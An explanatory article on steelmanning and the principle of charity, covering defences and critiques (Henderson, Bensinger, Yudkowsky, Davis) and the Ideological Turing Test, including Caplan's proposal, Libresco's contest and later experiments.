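# Critiques of steelmanning and of excessive charity in argument

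## What steelmanning is and why people recommend it

Steelmanning is the practice of answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if nobody present has made it. The name reverses "straw man", the fallacy of attacking a weak distortion of an opponent's view. Philosophers already had a related rule, the principle of charity, but the word "steelman" developed on blogs and forums, where most of the debate about it has also taken place. Defenders recommend the practice as a way to find out whether they are wrong. Critics reply that it replaces the other person's view with one the steelmanner invented, and that some arguments do not deserve to be strengthened.

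Word Spy's dictionary entry *steel man* traces the phrase to a 2003 forum post joking that a certain straw man was so big and strong that he would soon turn into a steel man. It had its current meaning by October 2011, when Luke Muehlhauser's *Better Disagreement*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, described a steel man as an improved form of someone's position or argument, harder to defeat than the original. A year later the blogger Chana Messinger defined steelmanning as answering an opponent's case at its strongest, "even if it's not the one they presented". The last clause matters because it lets the steelmanner depart from what the speaker said.

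### The minimum wage, four ways

In *Strawmen, Steelmen, and Bad Faith* (2021), the economist David Henderson describes an argument that can illustrate all the terms. An advocate says that a higher minimum wage will benefit people who now earn less than the new minimum and will have no downsides for them. Henderson answers that some of the least skilled workers will lose their jobs, and that some of those who keep their jobs will lose non-wage benefits.

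The principle of charity is the rule that a listener should take an unclear statement or argument in its most reasonable plausible sense. For example, "no downsides for them", said of low-paid workers, could mean that not one of them will ever be worse off, or that they will come out ahead as a group. Few people would defend the first claim on reflection, so a charitable listener assumes the second. A reading is plausible only if the speaker could have meant it.

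A straw man is a distorted or invented version of an opposing argument, which a critic uses because it is easy to refute. For example, a critic might answer an argument for a higher minimum wage with "So you think the government can make everybody rich by decree. Why not $500 an hour?" In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call an outright invention a "hollow man", which is often introduced with "some say" and attributed to no one. In ordinary usage, "straw man" covers these inventions too.

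A weak man is a bad argument that some people really make, which a critic quotes accurately but presents as if it stood for their whole side. For example, a supporter of the minimum wage might claim online that every employer could double its payroll tomorrow and never notice. The critic quotes the claim, refutes it, and concludes that the case for the minimum wage has failed. The blogger Scott Alexander's definition, which *What Are the Limits of the Weak Man* quotes, limits the term to arguments that only a few unrepresentative people hold. Aikin and Casey also apply it when a critic picks out the worst of several arguments that one person gave. In their example, someone refutes the claim that local food saves fuel and then dismisses the whole local-food movement without refuting its other reasons.

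They add that neither distortion nor picking a weak target is a fallacy in itself. A music teacher who tells a pupil that the violin sounds like a tortured cat is exaggerating to help the pupil hear a fault, and someone may refute a silly argument just to get it out of the way. These moves become a problem when the arguer uses the easy victory to close the discussion or to portray the other side as incompetent.

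A steelman is a stronger version of an opposing argument than its holder gave, and to steelman is to build that version and answer it. For the case in favour of a minimum wage, Henderson names the obvious candidate, the argument from monopsony, which here means a labour market with one dominant employer. Suppose a single warehouse does nearly all the hiring in a town. It employs ten people at $12 an hour, and to attract an eleventh it would have to offer $13. Since it cannot easily pay the newcomer more than everyone else, the eleventh worker costs $13 plus a $1 raise for each of the other ten, or $23 an hour in all. If that worker would bring in $22, the warehouse does not hire. If the law sets a minimum of $13, the warehouse must raise the pay of the first ten whether or not it hires. An eleventh worker then adds only $13 to its costs, so it hires. Pay and employment both rise, at least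 until the minimum passes $22.

To answer this version, a critic would need evidence about how much power employers have over wages, because it is no longer enough to reply that some workers will lose their jobs.

### What people mean by charity

People use the word "charity" for at least three activities, and it is quite possible to approve of one and dislike another.

The principle of charity proper is to settle an ambiguity in the speaker's favour. In *Against Steelmanning* (2018), Edward Clint insists that charity applies only when a listener has to choose among plausible readings, whereas a steelmanner edits the argument whether or not anything in it was unclear. Taking "no downsides" as a claim about low-paid workers in general is charity in Clint's sense.

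Strengthening the argument a person gave goes further. Suppose the advocate makes clear that "no downsides" meant no downsides for any worker. A helpful opponent could drop that claim, keep the rest, and argue that some jobs will go, but the raises for everyone still employed will be worth more than the lost pay. This corrects one faulty step and leaves the reasoning recognisably the advocate's.

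Finding the best argument for the conclusion, whether or not the person gave it, abandons the advocate's reasoning. The monopsony argument supports the same policy, but it depends on the power of employers, which the advocate never mentioned. "Steelmanning" can mean either repairing the person's argument or replacing it, and writers often don't say which they are defending.

KevinDC, a commenter on Henderson's post, tried to clarify the term by distinguishing "conversational" from "subject" steelmanning. Conversational steelmanning means taking each step of an argument as generously as the speaker's words allow. Subject steelmanning means setting out the strongest arguments on an issue in general, which KevinDC thought belonged more to teaching than to conversation. The conversational kind sounds much like plain charity, so even people trying to clarify these terms use them differently.

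The law professor William Baude took up the same problem after a friend asked whether steelmanning was merely a new label for charity. In *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a post on the law blog the Volokh Conspiracy, he says the main difference is that a charitable reader is interpreting a particular author. Someone reading a judge's opinion charitably must at some point admit that the judge rejected the better argument or would never have thought of it, while a steelmanner can use that argument anyway. Baude also notes that charity can make an argument easier to dismiss. A reader who finds a judge's reasoning odd may charitably assume that it rests on the judge's political philosophy, then reject both the philosophy and the reasoning without ever considering why the reasoning might be persuasive. Steelmanning guards against this because steelmanners look for the version of the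 argument that comes closest to persuading them.

Charity means something different in the philosophy of language. Donald Davidson, the philosopher most closely associated with the principle, saw it as a condition for interpreting speech at all, rather than a courtesy in debate. He argued that we cannot work out what a stranger's words mean without assuming that the stranger is broadly logical and right about the world we share. He therefore thought the word "charity" was a misnomer.

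### Why fix an opponent's argument

In 2008 Steven Kaas gave advice on the blog Black Belt Bayesian that defenders of steelmanning still quote. Kaas wrote that people who want to be on the right side of a dispute will refute their opponents' arguments, while people who want to produce truth will fix those arguments first. Kaas added that one must fight not only the creature one meets but also "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse".

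A failed argument is only weak evidence against its conclusion, because people often make bad arguments for true claims. If the advocate's case for a higher minimum wage fails because some workers do lose their jobs, the policy may still be good, and an opponent who stops there has learned little about it.

Muehlhauser presents Kaas's advice as the top of a ranking. The essayist Paul Graham had arranged kinds of disagreement on a scale from name-calling at the bottom to refuting an opponent's central point at the top. Muehlhauser's version has one more level, credited to Kaas's blog, which is to improve the opponent's argument and then refute its central point. As an example, Muehlhauser cites a 2009 paper by the philosopher Erik Wielenberg on Richard Dawkins's argument that a God would have to be enormously complex and therefore enormously improbable. Wielenberg, an atheist, tries to repair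 the argument's defects and then shows that the repaired version also fails. Someone who shares Dawkins's conclusion and wants to know whether this argument supports it learns more from Wielenberg's approach than from a refutation of Dawkins's own wording.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether debaters should tell opponents how their arguments could be improved. One reader saw little to gain from presenting an improved argument that the debater can still defeat. This reader thought the debater must say so if the improved argument wins, and considered that possibility the whole purpose of building it. Another saw some use in presenting even the beatable version, because an opponent who has lost the argument may later think of the same improvement alone and return to the old view with nobody there to answer it. *The Eightfold Path to Enlightened Disagreement* recommends that both sides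 look for the improvement together, because a debater should want the version of the opponent's argument that defeats their own.

The fullest defence is Zack M. Davis's *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (January 2024). The ITT, or Ideological Turing Test, checks whether someone can state an opposing view so well that its holders take them for one of their own. Davis thinks this is less useful than steelmanning. To argue from self-interest rather than generosity, Davis imagines two people whose only selfish aim is to have accurate beliefs. When one of them receives a flawed criticism, rebutting the flaw teaches them nothing, but fixing the criticism may expose a real weakness in their own ideas. By the same reasoning, they should be pleased when the other person fixes a criticism they made.

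Davis compares this with programming. Programmers often modify a change suggested by a colleague or a language model before accepting it, and they do this so routinely that they have no special word for it. It works because the colleague notices a fault the programmer missed, and the programmer notices a fault in the proposed fix because they know something the colleague couldn't have seen in the first draft. Davis sees no reason why criticism of ideas should work differently.

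Another defender, writing in May 2023, is just as frank about the selfishness and gives a more everyday example. Someone who doesn't much like dogs is feeling low, and a friend tells them to get one. The friend mostly talks about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to the listener. But the friend also mentions that their own dog lies next to them and makes the house feel less empty. The listener focuses on that and realises that they should get a cat.

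This stretches the word, because a steelman of the friend's argument would presumably still be an argument for a dog, whereas the listener has kept one premise and dropped the conclusion. But it fairly reflects what the defenders want, which is to find whatever is valuable in the other person's thinking, even if that person would no longer recognise it.

Steelmanning also has a more formal use in teaching. Lawyers need to know the best arguments against their own position. Baude finds that students agree with this in principle but then sincerely report that the arguments against their position all happen to be bad. Reading cases only partly helps, because judges' opinions vary in quality and may miss the strongest point. Baude therefore sometimes sets an exam question that asks students to write both sides of an argument. He grades them on the worse of the two, so they gain nothing by polishing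 the side they already like. He offers this as a teaching device and does not claim to have measured its effect.

Baude thinks steelmanning is particularly useful with people who start from different premises. A steelmanner who rejects the premise behind an argument has to look for another, closer to their own views, that would support the same conclusion, though it would be easier to stop at the disagreement. In the minimum wage debate, someone who cares little about redistribution but a good deal about competitive markets can dismiss an appeal to fairness, but will find the warehouse example harder to dismiss.

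Aikin and Casey, who call the practice "iron manning" and have serious reservations about it, grant that it has ethical as well as intellectual uses. Members of underrepresented groups may need listeners to interpret them generously for their interests to be heard at all. Aikin and Casey also give a classroom example, in which a student complains that John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment where people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be, seems impossible because nobody could know what they would want. The professor answers as though the student had objected that our social relations make us who we are. The student almost certainly didn't have such a developed objection in mind, but now has an example of a better one.

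Nearly all of this assumes that the question matters more than the person. A reader replying to Davis made this point, saying steelmanning is best for positions rather than for people. For a legislator deciding how to vote on the minimum wage, it doesn't matter whether anyone has actually made the strongest argument for it. Someone who wants to know why a neighbour supports the policy, or who hopes to change the neighbour's mind, needs the neighbour's actual reasons, and Henderson declines to supply the monopsony argument in conversation for roughly that reason. Davis's argument also relies on two selfish truth-seekers, who are less common than it requires. In a later review of the post, Davis wrote that people seldom volunteer arguments for the other side because most disagreements are disguised conflicts.

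The case for steelmanning also assumes that the repair improves the argument, and the comparison with programming makes that assumption look safer than it is. A programmer can run the altered code to see whether it works. Mathematicians are in nearly as good a position, and a reader of Muehlhauser's post called them a special case because in mathematics it is clear which arguments are doubtful. There is no such test for an argument about the minimum wage, so the steelmanner has to rely on what seems strong to them, and may remove something the other person had right, mistaking it for a flaw. Davis concedes that some people who believe they are steelmanning build worse arguments than the originals, and would have them first show that they can state the original.

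## The objection that a steelman replaces the other person's view

Steelmanners have to judge an argument's strength by their own beliefs, and critics think this makes the practice least reliable where people disagree most deeply.

When a step in an argument seems wrong to a listener, the speaker may have made a mistake or may hold a premise that the listener rejects, and it is hard to tell which. The listener assumes a mistake and replaces the step with one that seems more plausible because it fits the listener's own premises. If the two people disagree about the speaker's premise, the replacement removes the subject of their dispute. The listener can then accept or refute the new argument without having considered the original.

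Ozy Brennan made this objection in a 2016 blog post, *Against Steelmanning*, using the example of a Marxist and a liberal. In a comment on Addison's *In favor of steelmanning* (2023), Brendan Mooney took the example to show that someone who looks for the form of an argument that seems strongest to them can miss its most important insights.

Suppose, for example, a Marxist says that employers exploit workers by keeping part of the value they produce, and that a higher minimum wage would return some of it. A liberal who thinks competitive wages are fair finds this unconvincing, but knows the monopsony argument, that some employers have too much power over pay, and assumes the Marxist means that. The liberal sees this as a clear improvement. But it implies that the exploitation would end if employers had to compete for workers, and the Marxist thinks it would continue.

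A steelman can also replace the other person's values. One LessWrong commenter describes a person who supports a policy because of one value and meets an opponent who cares about another. Suppose a critic of the minimum wage cares mostly about employment, while a supporter cares mostly about fair pay. The critic constructs an argument that a higher minimum would create jobs, shows that it wouldn't, and considers the matter closed, even though the supporter may never have cared much about the number of jobs.

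The economics writer Noah Smith gives a political example in a Noahpinion post also called *Against steelmanning*. A Washington Post editor had asked him for a series of articles making the strongest case for Donald Trump's economic proposals, and he declined. Smith opposes mass deportation. He says his best honest argument for it might be that it does little for the country but law and order must come first, and its supporters would make a stronger case than that. Or he might argue that deportation would make room for more legal immigration, which most of its supporters don't want. They would suspect him of sabotaging their case or mocking them. He could instead argue like a hired lawyer, but he considers that dishonest. He does think steelmanning can work well in a group whose members all argue in good faith and want the truth.

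Zack M. Davis thinks ordinary reading comprehension is usually enough to prevent such mistakes. In the comments on *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis says that people should steelman only when a genuine improvement occurs to them. A reader replied that someone who has misunderstood a position can wrongly believe they have improved it. The reader imagines someone who has five reasons for a position but mentions only two, because one seems too obvious to state and the other two would take too long to explain. The listener slightly misunderstands the two stated reasons and tries to improve them. The new versions may be weaker than the originals, because the listener doesn't know what made the originals strong.

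### Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the change in advice

Two prominent figures in the community that popularised steelmanning came to reject it as a way of dealing with other people. Rob Bensinger collected their statements in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022).

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in 2017 that he tries to avoid steelmanning as well as strawmanning. He would rather find the most important premises behind a person's most important decisions and respond to those. He also finds it unsatisfying to deal with steelmen of his own arguments, "which rarely resemble my actual views". He is the best judge of whether a steelman resembles his views, but this is one person's experience, and it doesn't show whether any of those steelmen were good arguments.

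Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had commented on Brennan's post the year before. He thought steelmanning was useful, but not for communication. Someone who has heard about quantum mechanics only from the spiritual author Deepak Chopra doesn't know whether physicists have a better version. Imagining what an intelligent defender might say protects that person from rejecting a serious idea because of a silly account of it. In conversation, doing this usually implies that the other person's account is just as confused.

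Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. A listener may say "on my assumptions, the most plausible thing that sounds like this is...", which reveals those assumptions to the speaker. A listener who really believes the steelman may also reject the speaker's reason for a claim, accept the claim for a different reason, and ask whether that is enough to move on. The speaker is entitled to say no, because a later step in the argument may depend on the original reason.

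He was blunter in a private Facebook thread in February 2017, where he said that he and Karnofsky were both on record as saying that people should stop steelmanning each other. He said that a steelman is usually weaker than the real argument, and that if the other person has no good argument, it is false to pretend otherwise. He added that people who want to look for better arguments should do so without involving the other person.

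In a later review of *On the Contrary*, Davis complains that the community's advice had reversed in less than ten years. In 2008, Kaas advised people to fix their opponents' arguments, and in 2017 people were hearing that this was bad, on the grounds that "Eliezer and Holden" had said so.

The tone changed, but Davis overstates the reversal. Yudkowsky appeals to authority in the first sentence of his message and then gives reasons. He also keeps much of Kaas's advice, since he still allows people to look for the best argument against their own position, but he rejects treating that argument as the other person's. Davis's comparison with programmers, who fix each other's suggestions, is a better objection to the demand that people do this work alone.

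### Belief as a question of fact

Bensinger generalizes the objection. He argues that what someone believes is a question of fact, like what they had for breakfast, and that the answer may well be foolish. He thinks steelmanning and charity tempt people to treat the question as a game in which every player should get a fair number of points and more credible views earn more. A listener who replaces the person's false belief with a better one finds it harder to notice the mistake and to understand what the person does because of it.

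Suppose the advocate of a higher minimum wage really thinks that no worker will be worse off. Then the charitable reading of "no downsides for them", as a claim about low-paid workers in general, is wrong. It makes the advocate look more careful than they are, and a listener who relies on it will be surprised when the advocate dismisses evidence of job losses.

Bensinger objects to the word "charity" even more than to "steelmanning". Someone who offers a steelman has at least announced a change to the argument, but someone who claims to be charitable may be looking for the speaker's real view, improving it, or just being kind, and the listener may not know which. Bensinger approves of kindness and wants people to correct their bias towards thinking badly of opponents. He calls this correction "non-uncharitableness" and keeps the ugly double negative on purpose, because "charity" sounds like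 something one can never have too much of, while a correction for bias should stop when the picture is accurate.

He suggests keeping these aims apart by practising cases where they conflict. For example, a person can be friendly while interpreting someone as saying something implausible, or can understand an opponent better by paying attention to the opponent's less plausible claims.

One reader of the post doubted that the confusion does much harm and asked for examples. In their experience, people use "charity" only to mean not being unfair. Another reader had heard about an argument-mapping website, whose name they couldn't remember, where the moderators took the principle of charity to mean that people are basically good. The moderators banned cynical arguments, so users couldn't properly debate corruption or hidden motives. This account is secondhand, but it shows how a rule about interpreting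 people can become an assumption about what they are like.

In 2019, Bensinger saw some value in the ambiguity because it can let people abandon a bad claim without embarrassment, by saying they meant the charitable version all along. He later decided that the word was not worth keeping.

Bensinger's point about facts is hard to dispute, but it doesn't rule out charity in the narrow sense of choosing among plausible readings. Most people don't mean absurd things most of the time, so if a sentence has a sensible reading and an absurd one, the sensible one is usually the better guess about what the speaker believes. His criticism applies when the listener prefers the sensible reading even though the speaker has given good evidence of meaning the absurd one.

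### Henderson's reasons for answering the argument given

In his Econlib post, David Henderson gives four reasons for not presenting the monopsony argument to someone who has defended the minimum wage badly.

Henderson wants to deal with people as they are. The advocate has presumably argued in good faith, and bringing in a different argument partly dismisses the idea that the advocate believes the original one. Henderson thinks this borders on bad faith on his part. He also sees arguments as conversations, and supplying the next move himself would deny the advocate the chance to respond to the last one.

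Henderson's third reason is that a steelman implicitly accuses the other person of bad faith. Offering a better argument for a higher minimum wage suggests that the advocate wanted the policy anyway and was just looking for a justification. His fourth reason is that the advocate may seize on the new argument as that justification. Henderson can't know what the advocate is thinking, so he prefers to let his objection sink in and wait for the advocate to think of a better argument unaided.

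A commenter called Philo rejected the accusation of bad faith, arguing that people often sense a conclusion is right before they can explain why. An advocate may therefore have had the stronger argument vaguely in mind and stated it badly. Philo would quickly answer the argument given and then move on to the better one, particularly if an audience wants to hear it. This seems right, and it weakens the third reason considerably. It also partly meets the second, because Philo answers the advocate's own argument first.

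The fourth reason is about persuasion rather than accuracy. If the monopsony argument is good, an advocate who adopts it has learned something, whatever the motive. To protect the advocate's habits of thought, Henderson holds back a consideration he knows to be relevant. Another commenter, Jon Murphy, asked whether he was harming students by suggesting stronger arguments for their papers. Henderson didn't think so, and admitted that he needed to resolve the contradiction.

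Henderson also describes a talk he gave about 20 years earlier, where someone in the audience made an easily refuted argument against a deregulation proposal. The questioner was nodding and following as Henderson explained what was wrong with it, until a friend of Henderson's, a firm believer in steelmanning, interrupted to say that Henderson should deal with the better arguments. The questioner lost interest and dropped out. Henderson thinks this hurt the questioner's intellectual growth, though he says he can't prove it. But interrupting them and calling the questioner's argument weak in front of an audience might have ended the conversation even without a steelman.

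### Whether a steelman is a kind of straw man

Some critics call steelmanning a form of strawmanning. In his post on Skeptic Ink, Edward Clint says a straw man is wrong because it dishonestly misrepresents what someone said, not because it is weak. If a critic accurately reports a terrible argument and demolishes it, the person who made the argument is responsible for the result. By the same logic, a flattering misrepresentation is still a misrepresentation. Clint cites Scott Aikin and John Casey, who classify the "iron man", their name for a steelman, as a type of straw man.

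Calling a steelman a straw man stretches the usual meaning of the term, since a steelman isn't built to be easy to refute. But Aikin and Casey judge a distortion harmful when the arguer uses it to close the discussion or make the other side look incompetent, and a steelman can be used to do both. A critic who announces "I have refuted the best case for your view" claims more than one who refutes a single bad argument, and the claim is false if the critic invented the supposed best case.

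The obvious remedy is for steelmanners to say whose argument it is. Addison says a steelman should be the strongest version of a view according to the person building it, and compares the result to fan fiction about someone else's idea. Steelmanners should say that the argument is their own spin and that they may not be able to state the original view accurately. Chana Messinger liked the comparison because it removes the suggestion that steelmanners can express other people's views better than those people can. Labeling a steelman this way also meets much of what the critics ask for. Bensinger mainly asks people to admit that they are changing the subject to something the speaker's statement reminded them of, and people who use the phrasing Yudkowsky allows roughly do that.

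The other remedy is to ask whether the speaker accepts the new version. Cornelius Dybdahl, who has called steelmanning an insidious form of strawmanning, thinks this isn't enough. When readers objected that a steelman by definition needs the other person's approval, Dybdahl added a rejected steelman to the post's example and said the criticism still held. Dybdahl describes exchanging hundreds of emails over several months with someone who kept offering improved versions of Dybdahl's position, each of which Dybdahl had to correct. Dybdahl accepts that steelmanning works between people who share most of their assumptions. When they don't, the speaker can spend the whole conversation rejecting versions and never get back to the original argument.

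A little informal evidence suggests that people rarely accept such versions. A LessWrong commenter describes an exercise by the philosopher Peter Boghossian, who asks two people on opposite sides of an issue to write down their best reason and then guess what the other wrote. The guess is usually wrong. Boghossian then asks whether the guess is better than the real reason, and the commenter couldn't recall anyone ever saying yes. People may, however, be reluctant to admit that an opponent has improved their case.

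### The reply that all understanding is translation

One reader replied to Bensinger that his distinction between understanding an argument and altering it is too clean. Listeners have to translate a speaker's thinking into their own terms, the reader argued, which requires considering what would make sense. If someone with an unfamiliar dialect keeps talking about putting "cake" in a purse, a helpful listener starts to wonder what the speaker means by "cake" instead of obstinately insisting on the dictionary definition.

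The same reader once argued about free will for more than an hour with a religious acquaintance. The reader defended compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if prior causes determine everything we do. At the end, the acquaintance said the reader had to be right in some sense, because humans have free will and God nevertheless knows the future perfectly. The acquaintance had objected only to details of the wording, which seemed very misleading. The reader considered the remark about God an excellent religious translation of compatibilism, and thought an earlier steelman would have saved them most of the hour.

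That is a good case for offering a steelman early, as a guess the speaker can correct. The reader finds that people often accept such a guess, and are more likely to go quiet when someone uses pointed questions to make them correct themselves. But the story also depends on the acquaintance's approval of the underlying point, since without it the reader could not have known whether the translation was any good. The reader accepts a version of this, and recommends keeping track of both the best translation so far and the largest remaining mismatch.

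Translation can also lose the evidence that made an argument worth considering. In another discussion, a commenter imagines an ancient Roman who hears the modern argument that more welfare would promote equality. The Roman doesn't care about equality and concludes instead that more welfare would please Annona, the goddess of the grain supply. The Roman may trust this new argument because many intelligent people believe the original, but none of them has thought about what Annona wants. The Roman should therefore be as sceptical of it as of any other untested idea.

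### Whether people can steelman their way out of a belief

Phil H, a commenter on Henderson's post, argued that steelmanning is useless even for correcting your own views. Someone who rejects a policy has already considered what they think is the best argument for it and found it insufficient. If they treat every opponent's argument as a version of that one, they will never hear anything that could change their mind. Phil H wrote that "you can't steelman well enough to change your own mind", because anyone who could would already have done so.

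The objection assumes that people have finished thinking, but most have never tried to build the best case against most of their opinions, and they may find something new when they do. An opponent's bad argument can also supply an idea they were missing, as the case for a dog did for the person who ended up wanting a cat. Another commenter, Mark Z, added that nobody should assume the best argument for a view is one that its supporters have made. Phil H conceded that this was fair, but still wanted people to listen first.

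*Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (Catapano, Tormala and Rucker, 2019) provides some experimental evidence on this objection. In three preregistered experiments with 2,734 participants in total, people came up with arguments for a view they opposed. Imagining the perspective of someone who held that view made them less open to it.

Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019), an article from Rucker's business school, describes the procedure. The researchers recruited 484 politically active Reddit users and had them rate their support for universal health care from 0 to 100. They then told each participant to expect a debate with a 22-year-old man from Ohio, whom they had invented to hold the opposite political views. One group listed reasons someone might disagree with them about health care. The other group first imagined the man's life and feelings, then listed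 reasons he might disagree. Attitudes shifted by an average of 1.52 points in the first group and 0.39 in the second.

The researchers attribute this to the second group producing arguments that fitted their own values less well. In a later experiment, about 1,200 people considered universal basic income. Those who only generated opposing arguments moved 5.51 points, while those who took the perspective of a political opponent moved 1.72. Participants who imagined someone who shared their ideology but disagreed on this issue moved more than either group. The researchers also repeated the health care experiment with 998 people and found the same pattern, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*.

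Listing reasons from one's own point of view is fairly close to steelmanning, although nobody in these studies had to steelman an argument they had just heard. Imagining the man from Ohio is closer to what the critics recommend. Catapano says the people who did this were good at it and wrote arguments that the other side might really use, but they were also less persuaded by those arguments. The critics therefore seem to be right that arguments built from one's own values differ from the ones opponents would give, though such arguments also seem to be better at opening one's mind, as the defenders claim.

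The results count against the strict form of Phil H's claim, because people did shift their views after producing the opposing arguments themselves. But a shift of 1.5 points, or even 5.5, on a 100-point scale would leave most people on the same side of the question.

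## The Ideological Turing Test as an alternative

People who want to answer an opponent's actual view need a way to check whether they have understood it. Bensinger and Yudkowsky prefer the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) to steelmanning for this purpose. In an ITT, the opponents judge the attempt to state their view, whereas steelmanners judge their own steelmen.

### Caplan's bet

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the Ideological Turing Test on Econlib on 20 June 2011, in response to an interview with Paul Krugman, a liberal economist and columnist. Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think because they listen to them. He said that conservatives who try to explain liberals make bizarre claims, such as that liberals like trains because trains make people more open to collectivism. A commenter noticed that Caplan, in a post about representing opponents accurately,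 had left out Krugman's opening words, "In my experience with these things".

Caplan thought Krugman's claim was self-congratulatory but testable. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberals with social science PhDs in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting.

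Suppose 60 readers vote on which of six players is the impostor. If they can't tell the players apart and guess, each player can expect 10 votes, so an impostor who draws about 10 has passed. The standard deviation is about 3, so 13 votes could easily be chance, while 25 would mean that readers had noticed a difference. An impostor who drew only 4 would have seemed more genuine than the average real liberal. Caplan bet only that he would fool more voters than Krugman. If 12 readers identified Caplan and 30 identified Krugman, Caplan would win, having fooled 48 readers to Krugman's 30.

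He wrote that he expected to win because nobody could get a Princeton economics PhD in the 1990s without learning Krugman's kind of economics, but it was easy to get one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. Krugman didn't take the bet.

### Whether understanding a view counts against it

Caplan also claims that the test gives some evidence about who is right. He thinks a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it accurately and still reject it, and more likely to be correct if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing, as he thinks happens with free trade. He admits that the criterion is imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views.

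If most economists who understood the monopsony argument rejected it, a newcomer would have some reason to doubt it. But Caplan's criterion treats every rejection as a judgement on the merits. Someone may state the argument perfectly and still oppose a higher minimum wage because they employ low-paid staff, or because they care more about prices. Few people also master an obscure doctrine unless they follow it, so near-unanimous agreement among those who understand it may be very weak evidence for it. And where each side has members who can explain the other's position, the criterion counts against both.

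A more modest version is easier to defend. In the comments, the economist David Friedman recalled supporting Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, as a Harvard undergraduate in 1964. A friendly stranger asked him how anyone could. On issue after issue, Friedman gave an argument that the stranger had clearly never heard and couldn't immediately answer. Finally the stranger asked, tentatively, whether Friedman was joking. Friedman concluded that people who can't argue the other side about as well as its supporters shouldn't be too confident in their own views. That seems right, but it bears only on how confident the stranger should have been, not on whether Goldwater was right.

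### Bloggers try it

Within days, Caplan posed as a conservative in a blog post. He also linked to a piece by the economist Brad DeLong, which he presented as an attempt to pose as a follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. In the comments on Econlib (2011), one reader said that these weren't Turing tests because both men had signed their entries. Another thought DeLong was only making fun of Nozick.

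The law professor Ilya Somin, also a libertarian, made a more serious attempt to write as a liberal. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded, and in *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) he tried to work out why. His readers knew who he was and were on their guard. He had written in his usual restrained style, without calling free-market advocates apologists for corporations, although he thinks readers take such attacks as a sign of real belief. He had chosen to write about absolute poverty rather than inequality, partly because he finds the liberal case on poverty stronger. The liberal he portrayed was also the kind most like himself, with a utilitarian streak and a respect for mainstream economics. *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test*, a blog post by an outside reader, judged that he did okay, but that his liberal sometimes seemed more eager to dispute libertarianism than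 to defend anything.

Anonymity would have fixed the first problem. Somin's choice of issues and of which kind of liberal to portray is more interesting, because it shows the same fault that critics find in steelmanning. He set out to portray his opponents but drifted towards the version of them that he found most reasonable.

Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, ran an anonymous contest the same summer. Fifteen people, some atheists and some Christians, answered four questions as atheists and four as Christians, and readers voted on which answers were sincere. Libresco entered too. In *[Turing] Christian Answer #5* (2011), she wrote as a Catholic who had always felt that people fall short of what they ought to be and had found that only Christianity helped her fail less often. Libresco reported in *Christian Round Winners* that 78% of the 93 Christian judges believed her. Kat, a real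 Christian, convinced 76% but came first because more judges were sure about her.

One atheist convinced only 23%. *Unequally Yoked* (2011), a blogger's post named after Libresco's blog, lists several giveaways in that entry. The atheist wrote of faith in "our fellow man", where Christians have faith in God, which looks like a real misunderstanding. The atheist also repeated a word in a stock phrase about the Lord and Savior, and claimed to read the King James Bible while belonging to a study group that used a modern translation, but someone could understand Christianity quite well and still make those slips.

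Christians did better than atheists overall, and atheist judges found them more convincing as atheists than the real ones. This may not mean that Christians understand atheists better. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco explains that she had written boring questions for the atheist round, with answers that were easy to guess. One Catholic won easily because many atheist judges assumed that no Christian would enjoy the webcomic SMBC. Caplan also voted, and wrote on Econlib (2011) that he took dwelling on the problem of evil (why a good God would allow suffering) as a strong sign of a fake atheist. He had rarely heard atheists make much of it, but any real atheist who did would have lost his vote.

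The judges were also whoever happened to read the blogs involved, and they got tired. In 2012, Libresco gave each entry its own survey, and *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (2012) reports that the number of judges fell steeply as people worked through the entries.

That June, Libresco announced that she was becoming Catholic. Christianity Today's *Atheist Blogger Switches to Patheos Catholic Portal* attributed this to her thinking about the foundations of morality, not to the contest. Her case is awkward for Caplan's criterion, because she was a small piece of evidence against Christianity in 2011, when she was an outsider who could explain it and rejected it, and evidence for it a year later.

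People can fail an Ideological Turing Test even when they state their own views. Ozy Brennan later ran a contest between supporters and opponents of social justice activism. In *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, one supporter reports that 75% of readers believed the entry they wrote as an opponent, second only to an entry that 85% believed. But among those by real supporters, their sincere entry was tied for the one readers most often called fake. The supporter thought they might have written it too hastily.

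### Trials with more people

Psychologists had tried something similar long before Caplan. In 1972 Dawes and colleagues asked supporters of the Vietnam War (hawks) and opponents (doves) to write statements of each side's views. Each side then judged which statements of its own position were too extreme. Caplan, writing on Econlib, quotes the results from a later book on stereotypes. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 statements that doves had written for them and 11 of the 40 that other hawks had written. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by other doves.

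The book concludes that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme hawks were, while hawks hardly exaggerated at all. On these counts alone, a difference of five statements in 40 could easily be chance. More notably, hawks rejected over a quarter of the statements by their own side, so a test needs to measure how people respond to real allies before we can conclude much from how they respond to impostors.

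Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) built that comparison into *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of three British disputes: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. A reason written on behalf of the opposing side passed if people on that side agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons written by their own side.

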